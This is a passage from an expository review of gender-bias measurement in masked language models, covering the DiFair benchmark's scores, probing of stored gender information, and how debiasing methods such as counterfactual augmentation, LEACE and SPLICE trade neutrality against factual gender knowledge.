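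To provide a human benchmark, another annotator filled in the masks by choosing four words for each sentence from a list of gendered words and giving each a probability. Scored in the same way as a model, this annotator got 93.85 out of 100, which suggests that a careful reader can reliably tell the neutral sentences from the specific ones. The score is less useful as an upper limit for the models, because it comes from one person who could choose only from gendered words, whereas a model assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary.

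### Turning probabilities into one score

DiFair has lists of masculine and feminine words, from "he" and "she" to "wizard" and "witch". For each sentence, the scoring program finds the most probable word from each list and takes the difference, ignoring its sign:

gap = | P(top masculine word) − P(top feminine word) |

The *gender-specific score* (GSS), the *gender-neutral score* (GNS) and the *gender invariance score* (GIS) follow from the gaps:

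GSS = average gap over the gender-specific sentences

GNS = 1 − average gap over the gender-neutral sentences

GIS = 2 × GSS × GNS / (GSS + GNS)

All three scores range from 0 to 1, though Zakizadeh and colleagues report them as percentages. In the sentence about the person who stands up, BERT gave "He" 43.5% and "She" 19.5%, a gap of 0.24. Suppose it gives "She" 95% and "He" 1% in the childbirth sentence, a gap of 0.94. If these two sentences were the whole test, the GSS would be 0.94, the GNS 0.76, and the GIS 2 × 0.94 × 0.76 / 1.70 = 0.84.

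The GIS is the harmonic mean of the GNS and the GSS, so it is low if either score is low. A model that always gives "he" and "she" equal probability has a GNS of 1 but a GSS of 0, so its GIS is 0. A model that predicts "he" with certainty in every sentence has a GSS of 1 but a GNS of 0, so its GIS is also 0. An ordinary average would give both models 0.5.

### How the models scored

Zakizadeh and colleagues tested 12 models, including models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, BERTweet, which is trained on tweets, and XLNet, which learns by predicting words in shuffled order. The last column shows how often a model's top guess in a gender-specific sentence was a word from the gendered lists, even one of the wrong gender.

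| Model | GSS | GNS | GIS | Top guess is a gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.95 | 63.66 | 60.67 | 80.0% |
| BERT-large | 65.22 | 58.42 | 61.63 | 82.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 57.77 | 73.49 | 64.69 | 80.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 61.88 | 76.04 | 68.23 | 83.0% |
| BERTweet-base | 48.47 | 74.44 | 58.71 | 77.5% |
| BERTweet-large | 58.86 | 78.39 | 67.24 | 81.3% |
| XLNet-base | 53.49 | 88.67 | 66.73 | 93.3% |
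| XLNet-large | 57.32 | 89.93 | 70.01 | 75.9% |
| ALBERT-base | 25.26 | 95.66 | 39.96 | 50.6% |
| ALBERT-large | 42.36 | 91.03 | 57.82 | 73.6% |
| DistilBERT | 29.67 | 93.33 | 45.02 | 58.3% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 32.40 | 93.49 | 48.12 | 66.4% |
| Human annotator | 94.12 | 93.60 | 93.85 | – |

(The 93.3% for XLNet-base may be a copying error, since the paper gives exactly the same figure for its top three guesses.)

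The scores are easier to interpret as average gaps. BERT-large has a gap of 42 points without a cue and 65 with one, so it has a strong preference in both cases and a cue adds only 24 points. For XLNet-large, a cue widens the gap from 10 points to 57. For ALBERT-base, the gap goes from 4 to 25, so it has little preference in either case. A cue adds almost the same amount for BERT-large and ALBERT-base (24 and 21 points), but the harmonic mean is 22 points lower for ALBERT-base because its GSS is very low.

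GSS also varied with the type of cue. Ten of the 12 models had their highest GSS on sentences with a pronoun cue, and ten had their lowest on biological facts. XLNet-large, for instance, scored 63.6 with pronouns and 39.1 with biological facts. With a pronoun cue, the model usually only has to continue with the same gender, as in "he … his", whereas a biological cue requires it to connect "beard" or "gave birth" with a gender.

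Small differences in the table mean little. Zakizadeh and colleagues also report results for each source separately, and these don't quite match the overall results. RoBERTa-base has a GSS of 54.4 on Wikipedia sentences and 53.9 on Reddit sentences, but 57.8 overall, which is impossible if all three figures come from the same data. Random names and dates could account for some of the discrepancy.

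They consider the results consistent across the two sources. The models do rank similarly on both, but the levels of their scores differ. BERT-base has a GNS of 51.5 on Wikipedia and 83.6 on Reddit. Since Reddit supplies 34% of the neutral sentences but only 6% of the specific ones, a different mix of sources would change the GNS, and therefore the GIS, even if the models stayed the same.

### Larger models and compressed ones

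In all five families with two sizes, the larger model has the higher GSS, by between 4 and 17 points. Across all the models, Zakizadeh and colleagues find a moderate negative correlation between the number of parameters and the GNS, and infer that larger models tend slightly more towards one gender. Much of that correlation is probably due to the four smallest models, the two ALBERTs and the two distilled ones, which all have a GNS above 90. Within families, larger models aren't consistently less neutral, since the GNS rises with size for RoBERTa, BERTweet and XLNet but falls for BERT and ALBERT.

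*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) reports a similar split between using cues and staying neutral. The larger models it tested showed stronger occupational bias when filling in masked pronouns, but made fewer gender errors on Winogender, a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The errors they did make were more often stereotyped. A larger model can therefore be more accurate overall while a larger share of its mistakes affects people who don't fit the stereotype, such as female surgeons.

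Distillation compresses a model by training a smaller one to imitate its predictions. On neutral sentences, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa look less biased than BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, with a GNS 29.7 and 20.0 points higher, respectively. But their GSS is 28.3 and 25.4 points lower, so both end up about 16 points worse on the GIS. Zakizadeh and colleagues saw a similar rise in GNS and fall in GSS in most of the models they deliberately debiased.

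Zakizadeh and colleagues looked for the reason in how often the models' top guesses were gendered. BERT-base's first choice was a gendered word in 80% of the specific sentences, against 58% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa had no gendered word even in their top ten guesses for about 7% of these sentences, and ALBERT-base had none for 10%. The researchers conclude that the distilled models have become worse at filling gaps in general. If "he" and "she" both have low probabilities, the difference between them is also small, and the model appears neutral.

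This is probably only part of the explanation. From BERT-base to DistilBERT, the share of gendered top guesses falls by about a quarter, but the GSS falls by half, so some of the loss may be in gender knowledge itself. The check can't confirm this, because it counts "he" as a success even in a sentence about a woman.

Other evidence suggests that distillation does not reliably reduce bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022), which studied GPT-2, an early decoder, reports that distilled models were more unfair than the models they imitated. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, could not trace bias to a specific layer. Bias came more evenly from all the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in DistilBERT than in BERT.

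### Different models with the same score

DiFair's formulas don't fully match its definitions. The GSS ignores the sign of the gap, and therefore which gender the model prefers. If a model gave "He" 95% and "She" 1% in the childbirth sentence, the gap would still be 0.94. The following table applies the formulas to three invented models, listing the probability of "he" before that of "she".

| Invented model | Male cue | Female cue | No cue | GSS | GNS | GIS |
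|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every cue | 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Always prefers "he" | 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Reverses every cue | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A model that always prefers "he" fits DiFair's definition of gender bias exactly, because it favors one gender regardless of the cue. Yet it gets the same score as a model that follows every cue, and a better score than every real model that Zakizadeh and colleagues tested.

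One fix would be to subtract the probability of the wrong gender from that of the right gender and keep the sign. With equal numbers of male and female cues, the three models would then have a GSS of 0.80, 0 and −0.80. However, this requires someone to record the right gender for each sentence. Veloso and Schütze point out that DiFair's entries don't specify an expected answer, so they could use only the gap when they applied DiFair to newer models. According to *DiFair Benchmark*, the public code page, the released data leaves out the detailed labels, but researchers can request the original.

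Real models may rarely prefer the wrong gender with much confidence. On Veloso and Schütze's factual prompts, which specify an answer, Llama preferred the right gender every time and Olmo, another decoder, did so 98.9% of the time. But those prompts are shorter and simpler than DiFair's sentences. Llama also preferred the wrong gender in 5.5% of them once the 50 neurons were switched off. The missing sign is therefore most likely to matter for debiased models, which DiFair is meant to assess.

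A related problem with the GNS is that it ignores which gender a model favours in each sentence. Suppose one model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 in each of 100 neutral sentences, while a second model does this in 50 of them and reverses the probabilities in the other 50. Every gap is 0.40, so both models have a GNS of 0.60, although only the first consistently favours one gender.

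Zakizadeh and colleagues chose the absolute difference so that strong preferences in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. But this means the GNS measures how far a model is from an even split in each sentence, which is broader than bias as they define it. A signed average would distinguish the two models (0.40 for the first and 0 for the second), but on its own it would miss the second model's strong preferences, which might well follow stereotypes about jobs.

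It would therefore make sense to report both the average absolute gap, a, and the average signed gap, s, with male leans counted as positive. The part of the gap that leans male is then (a + s)/2, and the part that leans female is (a − s)/2. If a = 0.40 and s = 0.30, for example, the male-leaning part is 0.35 and the female-leaning part is 0.05. Most of BERT's gap probably leans male, given the consistent male lean that Ye and colleagues found.

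A further difficulty is that both scores depend on how much probability the model gives to gendered words in the first place. These two cases have the same 3-to-1 preference:

| P("he") | P("she") | Male share of the two | GNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The model in the second row looks almost perfectly neutral because it gives gendered words little probability. That can be reasonable. In another of DiFair's neutral sentences, "[MASK] argued that Japan was populated in two waves", the gap could easily contain "Scholars", and a reader who never sees "he" isn't affected by the model's preference for it. But the same effect raises the scores of models that are bad at filling gaps. DistilBERT's GNS of 93 is weak evidence of which gender it would favour if it had to choose one. In the sentence about the fighter's right arm, DistilBERT was much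 further from an even split than BERT on Ye and colleagues' formula, which uses only the ratio.

The same dependence can make the GSS understate what a model knows. On the factual prompts where Llama always preferred the right gender, the average gap between the masculine and feminine answers was only 44 points, apparently because much of the probability went to other words. On DiFair, Veloso and Schütze could test only the 112 sentences that end with the masked word, since a decoder can't use the words after it. Llama's average gap was 6.5 points in the neutral sentences and 45.6 in the specific ones. This corresponds to a GSS below that of BERT-base, but it isn't good evidence that Llama knows less about gender.

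Dividing both probabilities by their sum would remove the problem. The public code has an option called "no_normalization", so the script may do something similar by default, but its documentation doesn't specify which words the normalization covers. The published formula doesn't include this step. Zakizadeh and colleagues also explain the distilled models by saying that low probabilities lead to small differences, which only makes sense if the scores depend on the raw probabilities.

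### What counts as knowledge

The word "knowledge" raises a different kind of objection. Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, argue that AI engineers tend to treat knowledge as objective and neutral, regardless of who produced it. Drawing on feminist philosophy, they argue that what a society records as knowledge depends on who has the power to contribute. Engineers who call this record "knowledge" and contrast it with "bias" give it authority it may not deserve and make any harm in it harder to notice.

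Their main examples are Wikipedia and its database of facts, Wikidata. According to a 2023 survey they cite, only 13% of active editors in the Wikimedia projects are women. Women make up about 20% of the people in Wikidata, and Wikipedia articles about women are more likely to focus on their personal lives, even in the section on their careers.

Kraft and Soulier also ran an experiment comparing RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it that other researchers had supplemented with facts from Wikidata. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 100 on StereoSet's combined measure. The last two rows show how often each model completed a fact correctly, such as a person's place of birth.

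| Measure | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, all groups | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.2 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| StereoSet, all groups | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| StereoSet, gender | 60.5 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| Facts about women | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Facts about men | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

They conclude that adding knowledge does not solve the problem of bias. The overall scores support this conclusion, as does the persistent gap between facts about men and facts about women. For gender stereotypes alone, however, both supplemented models did better than RoBERTa on both tests and on a third, which measures associations between sentence vectors. The experiment therefore supports the claim that knowledge bases have gaps more strongly than the claim that they preserve gender stereotypes.

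Kraft and Soulier's argument applies to parts of DiFair, although they don't discuss it. Wikipedia supplies 77% of DiFair's sentences. In the sentence about the future president, the right answer is "his". A model might predict it from the name Martin Van Buren, which appears in the sentence, or from a general association between presidents and men. DiFair counts the answer as knowledge in both cases, although the same general association would count as bias in a neutral sentence about a president.

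The biological cues are more contentious. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (*Gender Trouble in Language Models*, 2025) object to bias research that treats links between bodies and gender as appropriate. They argue that a model that ties womanhood to pregnancy harms transgender people and women who can't or don't want to have children. They also worry about practical consequences, such as medical software that makes wrong assumptions about a patient's anatomy.

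Researchers gave 16 models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". All the models, including two versions of RoBERTa, favored conventional pairings, such as testosterone with "a man", and larger models tended to favor them more strongly (the rank correlation with size was 0.89). One model, T5-3B, consistently gave terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" lower probabilities than it typically gave random nouns such as "windscreen".

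DiFair shows a similar pattern. In all five families, the larger model has a higher GSS on the biological sentences. Zakizadeh and colleagues would call this an increase in gender knowledge, whereas Hafner and colleagues consider a stronger link between sex and gender a harm in itself. This disagreement is about what a model should infer from a person's body, so more measurements won't resolve it.

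The best reply on behalf of DiFair is to restrict "knowledge" to what a text establishes about a person by how it refers to them. If a passage calls someone "she" or "the lady", continuing with "his" misgenders that person, regardless of who edits Wikipedia or what one thinks about sex and gender. The restriction also protects transgender people, because the prediction then depends on how the text refers to them rather than on their bodies. It would exclude first names, which Veloso and Schütze use as factual cues, although they admit that names can be inaccurate.

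Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which are based on facts, from normative tests, which are based on values. Whether "the lady" takes "her" is a descriptive question about English. Whether a model should infer "she" from "gave birth" is at least partly normative, so a score that mixes the two kinds of test is hard to interpret.

In DiFair, 356 of the 984 gender-specific sentences have a pronoun or a gendered noun as their cue. Recalculating the GSS from only those 356 sentences hardly changes it. BERT-large gets 65.6 instead of 65.2, XLNet-large 59.1 instead of 57.3, and ALBERT-base 25.5 instead of 25.3. The other, contested cues therefore have little influence on how these models compare, even though DiFair's definition of knowledge includes them.

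## Bias as gender information stored in the model, and what removing it costs

CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and DiFair all evaluate a model using the probabilities it gives to words. Most products built on encoders don't use those probabilities. A CV search compares the encoder's vectors, and a classifier adds a small layer on top of them. A third account therefore defines bias as gender information in the vectors that a later system could use where gender should not matter.

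### The case for looking inside the model

Suppose a company that has hired mostly men trains a program to rank CVs using its past hiring decisions. If the vector for each CV makes the applicant's gender easy to read, the program will tend to use gender, because it helps to predict those decisions. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the company tested the pretrained model first and found that it gave "he" and "she" equal probability. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar set out this view in *Gender Encoding Patterns* and add that retrieval systems built on such vectors could pass stereotyped material on to chatbots.

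In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) show how bias can return after it seems to be gone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the classifier recognized women and men, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.76 with ordinary training and 0.32 when the training sample had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation.

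Orgad and colleagues then froze the network and trained only a new final layer, this time on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation rose to 0.70. They call this kind of debiasing superficial, because the network still held the gender information and anyone who reused the network could restore the bias by accident.

Another of their results limits the argument. When they left the pretrained RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a final layer on balanced data, the correlation was only 0.15, although nothing had removed gender from the vectors. The third account is therefore best understood as a claim about risk. Stored gender information makes unequal treatment possible, but the data used to train the final layer strongly influence whether it happens. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes how much gender information it stores.

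### Minimum description length probing

To find out what a network stores, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's frozen vectors. A probe can be accurate even when the network doesn't store the property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, to predict either each word's part of speech or a label drawn at random for each word. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probes were right 93.7% of the time for parts of speech and 96.3% for the random labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so their probe must have memorized them.

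Voita and Titov's alternative measures how much effort the probe needs as well as how well it does in the end. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors reveal the labels, her message can be short. Applied to the gender of people in biographies, the version known as the *online code* works like this:

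1. Alice sends the labels for a small first block without using the vectors. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits, so with two genders it costs 1 bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block. If the probe gave the true label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 0.07 bits when p is 95%, 1 bit when it is 50% and 4.3 bits when it is 5%.
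4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels remain.

The total length of the message, for n labels of which t₁ are in the first block, is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector)

where the sum runs over all the later labels. The *compression* compares this with the cost of sending every label without the vectors:

compression = n log₂ K / L_online

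Suppose there are 1,000 biographies, and encoding the first 100 gender labels takes 100 bits. A probe trained on those labels assigns the true gender a probability of 80% for each of the next 100 biographies, so their labels take 0.32 bits each. With 200 training labels the probability rises to 90%, and the next 200 labels take 0.15 bits each. With 400 it rises to 95%, and the last 600 take 0.07 bits each. The total is 207 bits instead of 1,000, a compression of 4.8.

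A probe that learns slowly needs more bits to encode the early blocks of labels, which is how description length detects memorization. In the ELMo experiment, the random labels took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173, even though the probe was more accurate on the random labels. When Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten differently built probes, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of them and description length for none.

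### Bias as a difference from an untrained copy

Even a network with random weights preserves something of its input, since a biography containing "she" produces different vectors from one containing "he". Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.61 for gender in a RoBERTa with random weights and 10.12 in the pretrained one. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar build this baseline into their definition. A model is biased at a given layer if gender is significantly easier to extract there than from the same layer of a randomly initialized copy:

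C_trained − C_random > δ

Here C is the compression and δ is a threshold, whose size the definition leaves open.

The paper's printed formula for C seems to be inverted. It divides the online codelength by the uniform codelength, which would give a value below 1 for any useful probe, and a lower value the more easily the probe could extract gender. But the reported values go above 20, and the paper treats higher values as more gender information. These results make sense only if C is the ratio given above, which also fits Voita and Titov's tables.

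Zakizadeh and Pilehvar probed every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, a popular encoder for retrieval. The models differed in their first layers, where BERT-base had little extractable gender information and BERT-large had a lot. After that, they all followed the same pattern. Compression fell through the middle layers until it was well below that of the random copy at a layer near the end, then rose steeply to its highest point in the final layer. ALBERT and a smaller Jina model behaved similarly.

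They suggest that the models first set gender aside in favor of general features of language and later reintroduce it. But each layer works only with what the previous layer passes on, so gender information in the final layer must also have been present in every earlier layer, including the one at the low point, in a form or at positions in the text that the probe could not easily use. By the definition, the layer at the low point is unbiased, even though it contains the gender information that makes later layers biased.

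The peak at the end could also have an innocent explanation. BERT and RoBERTa predict words, including "he" and "she", from the final layer, so gender information must be readily available there for them to predict pronouns correctly.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also conclude that larger models store more gender information. That may hold for the early layers, but in the final layer BERT-large has a slightly lower compression (23.08) than BERT-base (23.47).

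### When gender knowledge counts as bias

The biographies in Bias in Bios contain names and pronouns unless researchers remove them, so a gender probe can do well simply because the model's representations encode the word "she". Orgad and colleagues removed them in one of their experiments, but Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't mention doing so.

DiFair counts this ability as gender knowledge, which a model needs to follow "the lady" with "her". Under the definition in *Gender Encoding Patterns*, the same ability is bias, because an untrained network doesn't have it. BERT predicts the missing word from the final vector at [MASK]. If that vector contained no more gender information than an untrained network's, the model could not reliably choose "her" over "his". A model with a perfect DiFair score would therefore almost certainly count as biased under the *Gender Encoding Patterns* definition.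 Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, who proposed that definition, are also two of DiFair's three creators.

One way to reduce the conflict is to give the probe a more specific target. In a second experiment, Orgad and colleagues used sentences about people in various jobs, masked the pronouns, and trained the probe to predict from the job title's vector whether the job was stereotypically male or female. They introduced the job titles gradually, so that there were always new ones and the probe could not succeed by memorizing them.

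On this task the pretrained RoBERTa had a compression of 0.96, against 0.83 for the random copy. A value below 1 means that using the probe took more bits than sending one bit per label. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to work out whom pronouns refer to raised its compression to 1.98. The test set has only 40 job titles, so a probe has little to learn from, and the result is weak evidence that RoBERTa lacks occupational stereotypes. But the contrast with 10.12 on the biographies suggests that the high compression there comes largely from what the text says about a person, and much less from associations between jobs and genders.

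Defining bias as stored gender information makes most sense for a component with a known purpose. A program that ranks CVs has no legitimate use for the applicant's gender, even when the CV states it, so it has no gender knowledge worth protecting. A system that translates a biography or answers questions about it needs to keep track of whether the person is a woman. Whether removing gender information improves a pretrained model depends on which kind of system the model will be used in, and it may be used in both.

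### Five ways to debias a model

Debiasing experiments show how much this conflict matters in practice. Zakizadeh and colleagues ran DiFair on models treated with five common methods.

*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds copies of training sentences with the gendered words swapped. For "The guy programmed at his computer", it adds a sentence about a woman programming at her computer, so the model sees programmers of both genders equally often. Developers can do this from the start of pretraining or in a further round of training afterwards.

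*Dropout*, a standard training technique, switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one connection. Raising the dropout rate may weaken the network's associations between words and gender.

*Adapters* are small modules inserted into a pretrained network. In the version called ADELE, developers train the adapters on augmented text instead of retraining the whole model.

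*Orthogonal projection* removes the part of a vector that points in a gendered direction. In the simplest case, g is a vector of length 1 that points from female words to male ones, and each vector v becomes v − (v·g)g. Kaneko and Bollegala, who also proposed the AUL score, developed the version that DiFair tests.

*Auto-Debias* needs no additional text. It searches for prompts on which the model's predictions differ most between the genders, then trains the model to make those predictions more alike.

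### What debiasing does to predictions

The table below gives DiFair's scores for sentences with a gender cue (GSS) and without one (GNS), and a score that combines the two (GIS). The last column, calculated from the first two scores, shows how many points a cue adds to the gap between male and female words.

| Model and treatment | GSS | GNS | GIS | Added by a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, untreated | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 | 21.9 |
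| Augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 | 20.5 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 | 23.8 |
| Adapters | 34.32 | 80.21 | 48.08 | 14.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.50 | 60.46 | 59.97 | 20.0 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 | 5.7 |
| BERT-large, untreated | 64.83 | 58.70 | 61.61 | 23.5 |
| Augmentation | 44.34 | 84.26 | 58.11 | 28.6 |
| Dropout | 19.70 | 91.09 | 32.40 | 10.8 |
| Adapters | 48.22 | 76.82 | 59.25 | 25.0 |
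| RoBERTa-base, untreated | 57.99 | 73.38 | 64.78 | 31.4 |
| Augmentation | 32.77 | 82.58 | 46.92 | 15.4 |
| Dropout | 57.27 | 78.90 | 66.37 | 36.2 |
| Adapters | 42.23 | 70.67 | 52.87 | 12.9 |
| Orthogonal projection | 53.45 | 80.27 | 64.17 | 33.7 |

Augmentation makes BERT-base far more neutral, raising its GNS from 63.91 to 86.44, but it also lowers the GSS from 58.02 to 34.05 and the combined score by 12 points. A test that measured only neutrality would not detect these drops. Auto-Debias produces the most neutral BERT-base of all, but with a GSS of 13.91. Even when a sentence makes the person's gender clear, the model's best male and female words are on average only about 14 points apart.

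Only dropout ever raises the combined score, and only slightly, by 0.3 points for BERT-base, 1.6 for RoBERTa-base and 1.0 for ALBERT-large. In ALBERT-large, GSS rises from 43.19 to 50.98 while GNS falls from 90.71 to 71.43, so a method intended to reduce bias makes the model less neutral. In BERT-large, dropout instead removes most of the GSS. Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may have relied on a few pathways for gender, which dropout pruned.

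They conclude that debiasing usually damages gender knowledge. The last column of the table supports this more for some methods than for others. After Auto-Debias, a cue makes almost no difference to BERT-base, and after augmentation it makes half as much difference to RoBERTa-base as before. But for BERT-base, augmentation reduces the effect of a cue only from 21.9 to 20.5 points, and for BERT-large the effect grows. Much of the fall in the two BERT models' GSS after augmentation may come from losing a general preference for one gender, which widens the gap in any sentence, with or without a cue. The calculation is crude because, like DiFair, it ignores which gender the model prefers. Only scores that take the right answer into account could show how much gender knowledge is lost.

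The loss is also of a different kind from the one distillation causes. Distilled models often fail to suggest any gendered word. After augmentation, BERT-base's first choice in a gender-specific sentence is still gendered 71% of the time, compared with 80% before, but the model separates the two genders much less. After Auto-Debias, its first choice is gendered 63% of the time. One exception is RoBERTa-base with adapters, which chooses a gendered word first in just 16% of the sentences. That figure is hard to reconcile with the model's GSS of 42 and may be an error.

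It is not obvious why augmentation weakens the model's response to gender cues. If it swapped every gendered word in a sentence, "the lady … her" would become "the gentleman … his", and the cue would still predict the pronoun. One possible cause is incomplete swapping. If the software changes "her" to "his" but leaves the name Penelope, training on the new sentence weakens the model's association between Penelope and "her".

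Zakizadeh and colleagues varied the dates in DiFair's sentences and found that most models became less neutral with earlier dates. Augmentation and adapters largely removed this effect, but dropout and orthogonal projection did not.

### What debiasing does to stored information

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count debiasing as successful inside the model only if, at every layer, the debiased model has no more extractable gender information than it had before treatment and exceeds the random copy by at most the threshold δ. They report that only augmentation during pretraining met this standard.

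| BERT-large | GNS | GSS | Compression in the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 58.70 | 64.83 | 23.08 |
| Augmentation during pretraining | 84.26 | 44.34 | 11.98 |
| Augmentation afterwards | 84.56 | – | 20.34 |

(The GSS figures come from the DiFair paper. Its augmented BERT-large has exactly the same GNS, 84.26, as the one augmented during pretraining, so it is almost certainly the same model.)

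The two augmented models are equally neutral in their predictions, but gender is much easier to extract from the one treated afterwards. A developer who tested only the predictions would see no difference between them, which is a good reason to look inside the model. In a smaller example, BERT-base's GNS rose from 63.91 to 68.59 with extra dropout, but the compression in its final layer also rose, from 23.47 to 24.63.

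In the same table, the treatment that removed the most gender information also lowered the GSS by 20 points. That result is a success on one account of bias and at least partly a failure on the other. The treatment is also expensive, because the developer has to repeat the pretraining.

Even the best treatment, which halved the compression, left a person's gender easy to detect. A compression of 23.08 means that encoding each biography's gender took an average of 0.043 bits, the same as if a probe always gave the right gender a probability of 97%. The equivalent probability is 94% at a compression of 11.98 and just under 97% at 20.34. A company that wanted a CV ranker to be unable to detect gender could not rely on any of these methods.

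The output tests also rank the treatments differently. BERT-large with dropout during pretraining has the best GNS of the five versions tested (91.09) but the worst combined StereoSet score (54.95, compared with 63.99 for the untreated model).

### Removing stereotypes but keeping factual gender

If stereotypes and factual gender occupied separate parts of a vector, a developer could delete the stereotypes and keep the factual gender. Veloso and Schütze describe a pre-BERT version of this idea, a 2018 method for fixed word vectors that exempted words such as "queen" from debiasing. Keeping factual gender this way is harder in a masked language model, where the vector for "doctor" changes with the sentence and has to reflect a "she" elsewhere in it.

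In *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022), Limisiewicz and Mareček used probes to identify which parts of a model's vectors carry factual gender and which carry stereotypes, and tried to filter out the stereotypes while keeping the factual gender. Later researchers cite the paper both as an attempted solution and as evidence that the problem is difficult, because the two signals were entangled.

Most later work in this line uses decoders. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) edited the weights of three Llama models. They built on LEACE, a technique that changes a set of vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept from them. They chose the stereotypical gender of 219 jobs as the concept. Their version, 2DAMA, keeps a direction that LEACE would delete if that direction is linked much more closely to factual gender than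 to stereotypical gender. They defined factual gender with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen".

To measure the result, they gave the models prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" and subtracted the probability of "she" from that of "he". They then used a regression to estimate how much of this difference came from a word's stereotypical gender and how much from its factual gender. The table shows the percentage of each effect that remained after treatment.

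| Model | LEACE version: stereotype | LEACE version: factual | 2DAMA: stereotype | 2DAMA: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 40% | 49% | 49% | 64% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

2DAMA keeps more factual gender than the LEACE version, but over a third of the effect of factual gender still disappears. It also keeps more of the stereotype. For the smallest model, both effects are about 9% larger than with the LEACE version, so 2DAMA mostly removed less of both. The trade-off is clearly favorable only for the 13-billion-parameter model. Consistent with this, 2DAMA erased about 99% of the link with stereotypes in that model's edited layers, and between 54% and 69% of the link with factual gender.

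Their translation experiments show that removing gender information can make a model fairer by one measure but less fair by another. In languages such as Czech, a translator has to choose a masculine or feminine form for each job title, and in the test sentences a pronoun determines which form is correct. Applying the LEACE version to a translation model reduced the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical cases from 26.3 to 21.6 points, but increased the gap in accuracy between male and female characters from 2.1 to 17.7 points. A setting of 2DAMA that protects more factual gender information brought the gap between male and female characters down to 7.2 points, still well above where it began.

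*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a more exact solution called SPLICE. Both "plumber" and "king" make "he" more likely, so the directions for stereotypes and for factual gender overlap, and deleting one tends to damage the other. LEACE and SPLICE both change the vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the stereotype. LEACE does this with the smallest overall change to the vectors, while SPLICE keeps their covariance with factual gender exactly the same.

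Both methods reduced the effect of stereotypes when applied to the last layer of the smaller Llama 2. Before treatment, a one-point increase in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6. Afterwards the factor was 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLICE. A factor of 1 would mean no effect, so both slightly overcorrected. For factual gender, LEACE stayed closer to the model's original response: the factor fell from 15.7 to 12.1 with LEACE but rose to 24.3 with SPLICE. In Llama 3, SPLICE stayed closer, with the factor falling from 19.0 to 13.4, compared with 7.7 for LEACE.

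Holstege and colleagues also prove a result that matters for the CV example. If a developer trains a new linear classifier on the altered vectors without the usual penalty on large weights, its predictions will be the same whether LEACE or SPLICE altered the vectors. The choice can matter only when the rest of the model is left unchanged or when training includes the penalty. In a test with the penalty, which used BERT to identify professors' biographies, SPLICE's advantage grew as the correlation between gender and being a professor became stronger. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers of a network.

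All these methods require someone to decide first which gender associations are factual. This is easy for "king" and "queen", but for first names or pregnancy, the disagreement about what counts as gender knowledge comes up again, and no projection can resolve it.

### A debiasing study that did not test for lost knowledge

Many debiasing studies still report only the drop in bias and a general check on performance. A recent example is the study by Hossain and colleagues, whose occupation scores for BERT appear earlier. They used their score, MALoR (mean absolute log of ratio), to evaluate augmentation after pretraining.

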